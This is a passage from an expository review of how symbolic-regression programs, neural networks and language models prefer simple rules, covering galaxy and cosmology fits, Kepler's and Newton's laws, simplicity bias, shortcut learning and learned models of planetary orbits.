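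Every function also fitted the simulated galaxies considerably better than the real ones. On the simulated data the probability was spread across many functions, whereas on the real data the top five took almost all of it. Either the real galaxies do not follow MOND, or the scoring treats their errors too simply. If astronomers misjudge how much mass a galaxy's starlight represents, all the points from that galaxy shift together, but the scoring treats the errors in all 2,696 points as independent, so it probably exaggerates the evidence for the top-ranked function.

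*NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) analyses 48 galaxies from the same database and includes a similar control, in which its program recovered the planted structure. But that control tested how a galaxy's measured properties combine into g_bar, not the shape of the curve.

Measurements over a wider range have not settled the shape of the relation. In some dwarf galaxies, g_obs seems to level off at very low accelerations, while the bending of light around galaxies suggests that it keeps following a square root. The constant may vary too. In *MIGHTEE-HI* (2025), a sample of mainly low-acceleration measurements favoured a different g₀ from the combined sample. *The Radial Acceleration Relation in Galaxies and Clusters* (2026) describes a fit to 20 massive galaxy clusters that has the square-root form but a constant about 17 times larger than the one for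 single galaxies, a difference that the formula fitted to single galaxies does not predict.

### Cosmic expansion and inflation

The same problem appears in Desmond's two other applications. Standard cosmology predicts the expansion rate H of the universe at redshift z with a form of the Friedmann equation:

H² = H₀² · (Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³)

Here H₀ is the present rate, and Ω_Λ and Ω_m are the shares of dark energy and matter. On the 32 expansion-rate measurements discussed earlier, 38 functions had a shorter description than this equation. On a separate set of 1,590 exploding stars, 36 did. The winners were

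- H² = θ₀(1 + z)² for the 32 measurements
- H² = θ₀(1 + z)^(1+z) for the exploding stars

Under the scoring rule, the top-ranked equations for the two datasets were 1,240 and 136 times more probable than the Friedmann equation. Both datasets describe the same universe, so at most one of these equations can be the law. Both give H² as four times its present value at redshift 1, but at redshift 9 the first gives 100 times the present value and the second ten billion times. The Friedmann equation gives about 300 times if matter makes up 30 per cent of the total. Desmond considers it premature to reject the Friedmann equation on such limited data. The equation also follows from general relativity, which is supported by other evidence that the description length does not include.

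The search for the inflation function ranked the Starobinsky model, a leading theoretical proposal, 1,272nd when it used one set of operators and the prior that penalises only length. Two other textbook models ranked 8,697th and 10,839th. Because there were only three numbers to fit, the ranking mostly reflects the prior and is weak evidence of which theory is right.

### Kepler's third law as a hyperbolic tangent

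The correct formula for the planets is well established, whereas in the previous examples nobody knows for certain which formula is right. Under Kepler's third law, published in 1619, a planet's orbital period is proportional to the three-halves power of its average distance from the Sun. If the period P is in years and the distance a is in units of the Earth's distance, then P = a^1.5.

Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, tested 25 programs on 12 small scientific datasets, including Kepler's figures for six planets. Each program ran 30 times per dataset. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, had published the results earlier. For the planets, the equation listed as closest to the governing law was

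P′ = 1.98 · tanh(0.66a′ − 0.56) + 0.78

with an R² of 1.00. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. It is the logistic curve from the yeast example, shifted and stretched. The equation therefore gives the planets' periods a ceiling, much like the carrying capacity of a yeast culture.

The primes mark values that Aldeia standardised before the search by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread. The programs used three-quarters of each dataset for fitting, so the averages and spreads would have come from four of the six planets. The table assumes these were Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which makes the equation match the known periods closely. Kepler had no data for Uranus or Neptune.

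| Planet | Distance | Three-halves power (years) | Hyperbolic tangent (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.389 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Venus | 0.724 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Earth | 1 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Saturn | 9.51 | 29.3 | 29.4 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.1 | 42.3 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.9 | 42.8 |

The equation also interpolates fairly well. At a distance of 7.5, between Jupiter and Saturn, it gives 21.3 years instead of 20.5. Beyond Saturn it fails completely, because it never gives a period longer than about 43 years at any distance. Scaling by all six planets would lower that ceiling to about 37 years. Even within the data, the period it gives for Mercury is more than a third too long, but this barely lowers R² because Saturn's period is so much larger.

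Aldeia attributes such results to programs that fit noise while minimising error. That seems unlikely for the planets, since Kepler's figures follow his law to within a few per cent. Standardising the data probably did more harm, because it lengthened the law from five nodes, c · a^1.5, to nine, α(a′ + β)^1.5 + γ. The longer form is still a better equation than the hyperbolic tangent and one node shorter, so a preference for simplicity would have favoured it. The programs either missed the law or lacked a general power operator.

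Cranmer had earlier given the same problem to six programs in the original units. PySR's Pareto front contained the true law in all five runs, and DSR's did in four. The other four programs never recovered it exactly. Across nine historical laws, PySR recovered seven in every run but never found Planck's law of radiation or Rydberg's formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits. Cranmer's test was more lenient than Aldeia's, because the law could appear anywhere on the front and the programs could use all the data. PySR was also among Aldeia's 25 programs, so whether a program appears to recover Kepler's law depends partly on how the experimenter prepares the data and defines success.

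### Newton's law from the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) made a more ambitious attempt in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to train a neural network to predict how each body accelerates. One part of the network took two bodies and produced a quantity that served as the force between them. They then ran PySR on 500 examples of that part's inputs and outputs, and the best equation it found was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation.

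Lemos and colleagues' network learned one number for each body along with the forces, without being given any masses. When they re-estimated these numbers using the new equation, they obtained nearly perfect masses. The equation also predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network it came from. They attribute this improvement to PySR's strong preference for simplicity, which in this case removed the network's errors and kept the law.

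But the method started with a lot of physics:

- Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, with one unchanging mass per body
- Newton's third law, by which two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions
- forces that act between pairs of bodies and add up
- laws that are the same everywhere in space, because the network received only relative positions
- laws that are the same in every direction, which the researchers encouraged by rotating the training data at random
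- the distance between the two bodies, as a ready-made input for PySR

These assumptions reduce the problem to finding how the force depends on two masses and the distance between them. The data suited this problem well because the distances and forces span several orders of magnitude. The positions came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates orbits by fitting a model of gravity to observations, so the data had already been smoothed partly with the law that the program recovered from them.

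Lemos and colleagues state their assumptions openly and argue that no method can discover a theory without some. That is a fair defence, since Newton also built on earlier ideas about motion. But the result supports a preference for simplicity only within a framework that was already correct. The galaxy search had no such framework, and part of the question was whether Newton's laws of motion hold at low accelerations.

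### What single cases can establish

A successful recovery shows that a method can find a particular law from particular data with particular help, but not how often it would succeed on an unexplained dataset, because researchers are more likely to publish recoveries than failures. Someone who knows the answer can also unintentionally choose helpful variables and operators, and can recognise the right equation among several on a Pareto front. Cranmer's results on nine laws are more informative than a single success because they include the failures, but people had already found all nine laws.

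A search can still give a definite result when the law behind the data is unknown. Desmond and colleagues showed that the usual MOND functions are not the best short descriptions of their galaxy data. If their treatment of the errors is adequate, this holds whatever the true law is. Testing whether a search tracks the law still requires changing the law. For the solar system, this could mean simulating the same 31 bodies with a force that falls with the cube of the distance, then checking that the program reports an inverse-cube law. An earlier version of the method worked on simulated systems, which is a partial check.

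New measurements outside the original range can also distinguish a law from an equation that only fits the original data. Uranus and Neptune, discovered long after Kepler's death, follow the three-halves power to within about 0.1 per cent. Either planet alone would have ruled out the hyperbolic tangent.

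## Simplicity preferences that neural networks and language models learn

PySR and ESR favour short formulas because their designers wrote that preference into the code. Neural networks often favour simple functions too, although nothing in their code penalises complexity. The preference can come from a network's training examples or from its structure, which makes some functions more probable than others before training begins.

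### Random weights favour simple functions

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the sum. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. Large networks have more weights than examples, so a huge number of functions fit the examples perfectly, and most of these are useless on new cases.

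Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, asked why networks tend to find a useful function. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such lists. They measured a function's complexity K by how well its list compresses. A list of 128 noes is very simple, while a list produced by tossing a coin is complex because it hardly compresses.

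They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded the function that each setting produced. If all functions were equally probable, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. Instead, simple functions came up again and again, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K)

Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complex ones.

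The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, which cancels this preference almost exactly. All levels of complexity are therefore about equally probable, and the training data can determine which level the network ends up at. If the preference were slightly weaker, with each function's probability falling only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

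### What training adds

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given 64 answers, and one picked at random from these does no better than guessing on the other 64. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target, the function that generated the data, was simple.

To check that the simplicity preference was responsible, they weakened it by making the initial random weights eight times as large. With large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the output becomes erratic. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the much greater number of complex ones. After training, this network made many more errors on simple targets. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas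 the original network typically learned simpler ones.

Larger initial weights could also have affected training in other ways, so Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome from each network's untrained preference alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, that is 3.8 per cent for a function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and 0.1 per cent for one that is wrong on 10 per cent. The researchers multiplied these probabilities by how often random weights produced functions of each complexity. The results closely matched the complexity of the functions the trained networks found, for both sizes of initial weights. This is good evidence that the preference exists before training and that training mainly selects the functions that fit the examples.

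Both networks did badly when the target was very complex, as any method must on a list without a pattern. A network with a strong simplicity preference therefore finds the right function only when that function is fairly simple. Otherwise it usually returns a simpler function that fits the same examples.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity, much as an equation search limits the number of nodes. A learner that picked at random from the remaining functions did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as the limit increased above that. Raising the limit hardly affected the network with the strong simplicity preference. A learned preference can thus replace a limit that designers could set correctly only if they already knew the target's complexity.

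The pattern was similar for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger initial weights led to more errors, and the difference shrank when the researchers made the digit task more complex by giving a quarter or half of the training images wrong labels. The researchers could weaken the preference but not strengthen it much, so the experiments don't show whether networks would do better with a stronger one. The researchers also expect large language models to have other preferences from training that this account doesn't explain.

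In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that networks switch from simple to more complex features as the number of examples grows, roughly when the switch would shorten the total description. Until then, they rely on the simple features even if those are misleading.

### Which functions count as simple

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, proved a related result for layers of random logical rules. He illustrates it with a group of friends who are each either happy or sad. Your mood depends on Alice's and Bob's in one of 16 possible ways, all equally probable. For example, you might be happy only if both are, or you might copy Bob. Alice's and Bob's moods each depend in the same random way on Carol's and Dan's. Your mood therefore ultimately depends on Carol's and Dan's, again in one of 16 ways, but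 these are no longer equally probable:

| How you depend on Carol and Dan | Number of rules | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always happy, or always sad | 2 | 16.6% |
| Happy in one or three of the four cases | 8 | 5.3% |
| Happy in two of the four cases | 6 | 4.1% |

A layer can lose information that later layers can't restore. If neither Alice nor Bob responds to Carol, you can't respond to her either. Adding another layer of friends raises the chance that your mood is constant from 33 to 50 per cent, and adding one more raises it to 62 per cent. Beyond a certain depth, constant rules dominate and the preference for simplicity among the other rules no longer matters. That depth doubles with each additional input.

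In Fink's result, a rule is simple if it nearly always gives the same answer, which differs from most other measures of simplicity. The rule "copy Carol's mood" has the same probability as "be happy only when Carol's and Dan's moods differ", even though the first ignores Dan. The rule "be happy if either of them is happy" has a higher probability than copying Carol, even though it takes more words to state. The result concerns random rules without any training, so it supports Mingard and colleagues' account of untrained networks but doesn't show what a trained network will learn.

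Some functions are simple to describe but hard for a network to learn. The parity function, for example, outputs yes if an odd number of its inputs are yes. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews research that traces the difficulty to a lack of smaller patterns to learn from, because the relevant inputs give no information about the output unless all of them are used together. It also cites networks with specialised activation functions that favour complex functions, so a simplicity preference is not inevitable.

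For networks, as for formulas, simplicity depends on the choice of language. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with good predictions on new data. Calling a network's preference "Occam's razor" therefore doesn't justify the preference, which is a substantive assumption about which models are good. Mingard and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that networks succeed on so many scientific problems that their preferences must reflect something deep about nature. That success is some evidence that their preferences match nature, but the problems that networks have solved are as selective a sample as the known laws of nature.

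### Choosing a rule from examples in a prompt

Language models can also infer a rule from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. To study this, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in random sequences. Each symbol depended only on the one before it in half of the sequences, and on the previous three in the rest. Every sequence had its own probabilities, so the transformer had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

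A rule based on three symbols can reproduce any rule based on one by ignoring the other two, so it always fits at least as well. Yet the trained transformer used only the last symbol for the simple sequences and the last three for the others.

In a second experiment, the output was a linear function of either all ten inputs or only the first five. With five to nine examples of the five-input kind, a five-input formula and a ten-input formula could both fit perfectly but make different predictions. The transformer's predictions were closer to the five-input formula's.

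Deora and colleagues explain these results with Bayesian statistics. If X is a sequence of T symbols from an alphabet of V, and s is the number of earlier symbols that a rule uses, then for long sequences

ln p(X | s) ≈ best fit − ½ Vˢ(V − 1) ln T

where "best fit" is the log-likelihood with the best-fitting probabilities. This has the same form as the BIC, with Vˢ(V − 1) adjustable probabilities in place of a formula's constants. With two symbols and a sequence of 300, the one-symbol rule has two adjustable probabilities and a penalty of 5.7 nats, while the three-symbol rule has eight and a penalty of 22.8. The longer rule must therefore fit better by 17.1 nats, or 0.057 per symbol. If the sequence really depends on three symbols, the better fit outweighs the penalty once the sequence is long enough.

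The theory assumes that the transformer has learned to predict the sequences in its training mixture as well as possible. It explains why such a transformer would prefer the simpler rule, but not how the network carries out the calculation.

Three further results show how much the preference depends on that mixture:

- A transformer trained only on three-symbol sequences did not switch to the one-symbol rule when the sequence was simple.
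- As the share of simple sequences in training rose, transformers found it harder to learn the three-symbol rule and tended to use the one-symbol rule even where it was wrong.
- A transformer trained on one-symbol and three-symbol sequences used its three-symbol rule on sequences that depended on four.

The transformer tracks the truth on the two kinds of sequence it was trained on, because its answer changes when the planted rule does. It doesn't track the truth on other kinds. Like a prior learned from published equations, its simplicity preference reflects how often simple rules were correct in the training data. The general tendency that Mingard and colleagues found in untrained networks was not enough to produce this preference.

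### GPT-4 and newer models

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on strings of five to seven binary digits. Each example paired a string with a label of 0 or 1. The label was the first digit under the simple rule and the most common value among three of the digits under the complex rule.

Suppose the simple rule uses the first digit and the complex rule uses the majority of the second, fourth and fifth digits. Both rules label 10011 as 1 and 01000 as 0, so these examples are ambiguous. The simple rule labels 10101 as 1, while the complex rule labels it as 0. After ambiguous examples, GPT-4's answers for strings like 10101 matched the simple rule. After examples that fitted only the complex rule, its answers agreed more with the complex rule. Deora and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 uses the simple rule when both fit and can learn the complex one when only that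 one fits.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. There are only two possible labels, so when an example contradicts the first-digit rule, its label is always the opposite of the first digit. The rule "give the opposite of the first digit" therefore fits every example in the second condition and gives the expected answer to the final question. GPT-4 may have switched to that rule and never used a majority, which would also be a preference for a simple rule. The first half is more convincing, but the first digit is also the most conspicuous, so a preference for its position could explain the result equally well. Repeating the test with a single digit from the middle of the string would help separate a preference for position from a preference for simplicity. Each condition also had only 50 prompts.

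In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested much newer models against an exact standard. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a tiny computer that reads and flips bits on a tape. They gave shorter programs higher prior probabilities and calculated how probable each possible answer was after a set of examples. They showed the same examples to language models in 105 configurations, including leading commercial systems.

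The best models answered up to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 configurations whose probabilities the researchers could measure, those probabilities were further from the standard than random typing was. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the standard. After seeing more evidence, models also switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once for every two tasks they newly solved, compared with once for every nine for the standard.

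The study shows that a model can give correct answers without weighting hypotheses by this particular kind of simplicity, so high accuracy is not evidence of a general preference for short descriptions. It doesn't prove that the models were irrational. Nobody told them about the tiny computer or its priors, and a program that is short in the computer's five instructions may look odd in English or Python. The tasks were also selected, so the standard is not necessarily the best predictor for them.

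### Explanations with needless parts

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) asked language models to write down their hypotheses. Their benchmark, INABHYD, uses invented categories so that models can't rely on facts from their training. In one puzzle, rompuses and sarpers are both kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The model has to find the hidden statement, "dalpists are rainy". It could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which explains the same observations with three statements.

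Sun and Saparov score answers in three ways. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden statements exactly. The third score, quality, is zero if the answer fails to explain the observations. Otherwise, for a set of hypotheses H and the hidden set H*, it is

q(H) = [(1/|H|) Σ n(h)] / [(1/|H*|) Σ n(h*)]

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses in the set, and n(h) is the number of times the explanations use hypothesis h. The score is higher when each hypothesis explains a lot.

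For example, suppose the hidden statements are "Fae is a tiger", "all mammals are hairy" and "all rodents are mammals", and the explanations use each three times. A model gives the first two, used three times each, but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals", used twice, and "all squirrels are mammals", used once. It also adds "all cats are hairy", used once. Its five hypotheses are used an average of (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2 times, compared with 3 for the hidden statements, so its quality score is 2/3. When three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three answers to each of 100 puzzles, the score matched their majority choice 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based on length.

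Puzzles become harder as the category tree gets taller, meaning that it has more levels. In puzzles with several hidden statements, the averages were:

| Tree height | Statements given | Observations | Hidden statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

All models exceeded 80 per cent on both kinds of accuracy when puzzles had one hidden statement and a tree of height 1. Sun and Saparov report that with several hidden statements, accuracy fell from above 80 per cent at height 1 to below 50 per cent at height 2 for every model except GPT-4o, although puzzles at height 2 had on average only 0.5 more hidden statements. At height 4, each model still explained every observation in at least 20 per cent of puzzles, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

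Including eight solved examples in the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality at heights 3 and 4 when the examples came from trees of the same height. Examples from the simplest trees made little difference. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11 percentage points at height 1 but only 1.5 at height 4.

Sun and Saparov also examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards correct ones. Two models trained this way, GPT-5.4 and o3, consistently did better than Llama 3 70B. In shallow trees, they often explained nearly all the observations but matched the hidden statements less often, and this gap remained as trees grew. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because GPT-5.4 and o3 are also newer than Llama and differ from it in many other ways.

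Most of the seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. GPT-5.4 is the most recent, and its results suggest that newer models get better at explaining the observations before they stop adding unnecessary hypotheses.

### Do the two kinds of test conflict?

GPT-4 predicted as if it preferred the simpler rule, while the models in INABHYD often wrote explanations that were more complicated than necessary. These findings are compatible, because an unnecessary hypothesis may not change any prediction. In one INABHYD puzzle, all dropants are gompers. The right answer was "every gomper is rainy", but a model added "every dropant is rainy". The addition already follows from the right answer, so it changes no predictions, but the formula gives the longer answer a score of 0.5. A test of explanations can find this kind of redundancy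 even in a model whose predictions are perfect, which a test of predictions cannot do.

The tasks also require different abilities. GPT-4 only had to produce one digit, and the experimenters had two rules in mind. A model solving an INABHYD puzzle has to find a small set of statements among a great many possible ones. Weak accuracy fell sharply in taller trees, meaning that models often failed to explain the observations at all. Difficulty in searching the tree would cause these failures, but a preference for complicated explanations wouldn't. A long answer can mean that the system never found the short one, as with equation-search programs.

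The models also may not have been told that short answers were better. In their sample prompts, Sun and Saparov ask for hypotheses that "explain all observations" but not for as few as possible, although the human judges were instructed to favour concise answers. This may partly explain why solved examples helped, since they showed the models what kind of answer would score well.

Neither test can show that a preference for simplicity leads language models to the truth. In INABHYD the hidden statements are always the simplest explanation, so a model would not be penalised for generalising too readily. A cautious scientist who saw three rainy individuals might not conclude that all dalpists are rainy, but only that answer gets full marks. In the GPT-4 test with ambiguous examples, the examples fitted both rules, so neither was the true one.

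A direct comparison would give the same model the same examples, ask it to predict a case on which the competing rules disagree, and separately ask it to state its rule. In some of the puzzles, the correct rule should be complex, with enough evidence to identify it. If the model's stated rules often contradicted its predictions, the hypotheses in an AI scientist's report would be a poor guide to how it chooses equations or experiments.

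## When the simplest pattern in the data is an artifact

A simplicity preference does the most harm when the simplest rule that fits the data is an artifact. The system may then rely on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a network trained to tell water birds from land birds in photographs may learn to recognise water in the background. It then does well on birds in their usual habitats but mistakes a duck in a field for a land bird.

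### An instrument label that predicts the outcome

Suppose a laboratory wants a rule to predict which of its yeast cultures have stopped growing. Growth stops when there is too much alcohol or too little sugar. A rule that uses both variables is right for 98 per cent of cultures, and measurement errors account for the rest. The technicians also tend to move a culture to a second instrument once it has stopped growing. The instrument label therefore predicts the outcome for 95 per cent of cultures, although it is a consequence of the outcome, not a cause.

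The label gives a less accurate rule but a shorter one. Say that it takes 5 bits to state, while the other rule takes 25 because it has to name two variables and give a cut-off for each. The rest of the description length is for the outcomes. If a rule is right with probability a, each outcome takes on average

h = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits, which is 0.286 for the label and 0.141 for alcohol and sugar. The totals, in bits, are:

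| Cultures | Instrument label | Alcohol and sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 32 |
| 100 | 34 | 39 |
| 200 | 62 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 291 | 166 |

The two rules have equal description length at (25 − 5) / (0.286 − 0.141), or about 138 cultures. With fewer cultures, a program that minimises it selects the label.

Held-out data from the same laboratory would not reveal the mistake, because the label would be right for about 95 of the next 100 cultures. Even if someone tested both rules on those 100 cultures, the label would do at least as well as the other rule about one time in six, assuming the two rules make their errors independently.

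Suppose a second laboratory assigns cultures to instruments at random, and half of its cultures have stopped growing. There the label is right only 50 per cent of the time, while the rule based on alcohol and sugar is still right 98 per cent of the time. If half the training data came from each laboratory, the label's overall accuracy would fall to 72.5 per cent, and the program would select the better rule after about 28 cultures, 14 from each laboratory, instead of the 138 it would need from the first laboratory alone.

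### Networks that ignore better evidence

Neural networks tend to find simple functions because, as Mingard and colleagues found, far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme the effect can be. They built datasets with two classes and several features, and measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest feature needs only one piece, while in the complex features the classes alternate in five or seven bands.

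When every feature predicted the class perfectly, the trained networks used only the simplest one. The researchers tested this by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection with the class. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them and one simple feature. Four standard image networks behaved the same way with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck. They learned the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone.

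Another experiment closely resembles the case of the instrument label. The simple feature was right for 95 per cent of examples, and each complex feature was right for all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature classified every new example correctly, while those trained with it classified only 94 to 95 per cent correctly. The latter fitted between 98 and 99.9 per cent of their training examples, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature instead of learning the complex features that explained them. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately altered examples solved the problem.

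These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers relied on such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize but do not show that misleading features in real data are usually the simple ones. The preference for simple features also depends partly on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the activation function steered networks towards either half of similar two-part pictures, though with enough training they came to rely mainly on the simple half.

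### When a simplicity preference protects against artifacts

An artifact can also be more complex than the real cause, and then a simplicity preference helps to keep it out. Marty and colleagues tested both situations with a network that had to decide whether the handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape determined the answer, but the researchers added two misleading clues. One was the digit's colour, which is easy to learn. The other was a watermark at the edge of the picture, drawn from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the answer very well, but only a network that had memorised the patterns could use them.

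In the colour experiment, networks relied on colour when trained on few pictures and on shape when trained on more. In the watermark experiment, they relied most on shape at intermediate numbers of pictures, then switched to the watermarks once there were enough pictures to make memorising them worthwhile. More data of the same kind therefore removed the colour shortcut but led to the watermark shortcut.

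Marty and colleagues predicted the switches with the same calculation as in the yeast example. They estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, since a rule that takes more examples to learn contains more information. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports description length as an account of which clue a network uses, at least when the clues are as separate as these. However, the networks switched gradually, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses only one clue.

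If the yeast program can combine clues, more data bring the artifact back into its rule too. A rule that uses the label together with alcohol and sugar takes about 30 bits to state, plus only 0.069 bits per culture if the errors are independent. At about 115 cultures it becomes a shorter description than the label alone, and it remains the shortest after that, so the real cause alone would never give the shortest description, however many cultures the first laboratory measured. The combined rule would still be right 98 per cent of the time at the second laboratory, but a reader would mistake the instrument for part of the law.

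### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A network can also predict very well without learning either the real law or one simple substitute for it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

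The researchers then trained the network further, on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to find out whether it would generalise according to Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. PySR was run on the network's force predictions for five different samples of solar systems and produced five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The control used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, relative positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law from those predictions all five times.

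The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network follows, because PySR tends to return overly complex formulas when data are noisy, and the network's force predictions were poor. The better evidence of what the network learned is that its formula changed from sample to sample while the control's did not. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules for different situations. An overly strong preference for simplicity would not explain this, because one law for all solar systems is simpler than many local rules.

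Their experiments with the board game Othello found something more like a shortcut. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently kept the information needed to predict the next move and lost other details.

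In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. The formulas that PySR found in their answers were simpler than the transformer's but also wrong. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### When a network does learn the force

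Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits first to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly, and when Liu and colleagues tried to recover coordinates from the network's internal code for each bin, they got an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead trained new networks on ordinary coordinates and added noise to the inputs to teach the networks to tolerate their own small errors.

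The new networks predicted well, but whether they represented forces depended on how much of the past they received. A network given the last 100 positions represented the planet's path as an ellipse, as Kepler had. The researchers could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When a network received just the last two positions, they could read the force more accurately than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

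Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Limiting the network to two positions imposes a preference for laws that depend only on the recent past, and it succeeded because Newton's law has that form. A researcher who didn't already know this would have had no reason to choose two, and selecting for predictive accuracy would have favored a longer past, because networks given more positions predicted orbits more accurately.

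Kepler's ellipses are not an artifact, because they correctly describe one planet moving around a sun. They don't describe what would happen if another large body pulled on the planet. Liu and colleagues showed that the two-position network's internal values contain the force, but not that the network would use the force in a new task, so it is unknown whether it would pass the original test. They also had to know what to look for, and all their simulated planets orbited the same sun.

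Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to learning forces from a few examples. They scored how closely the predicted forces matched the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. A plain transformer scored 0.337. One that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its internal description of a body changes over time, scored 0.544. Its predictions were still far from Newton's law, and each network was trained only once.

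In the same study, one change improved prediction but made the physics worse. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies reduced the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063. But it also increased the drift in angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale.

Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law of gravitation from solar system data, using a network built around forces between pairs of bodies. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts their result with that of Vafa and colleagues, and warns that physics built in too rigidly can suppress the effect researchers hope to find. Lemos's network, for example, could not have revealed a failure of Newton's second law, because it used that law to calculate every acceleration.

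### Many mechanisms and a single account

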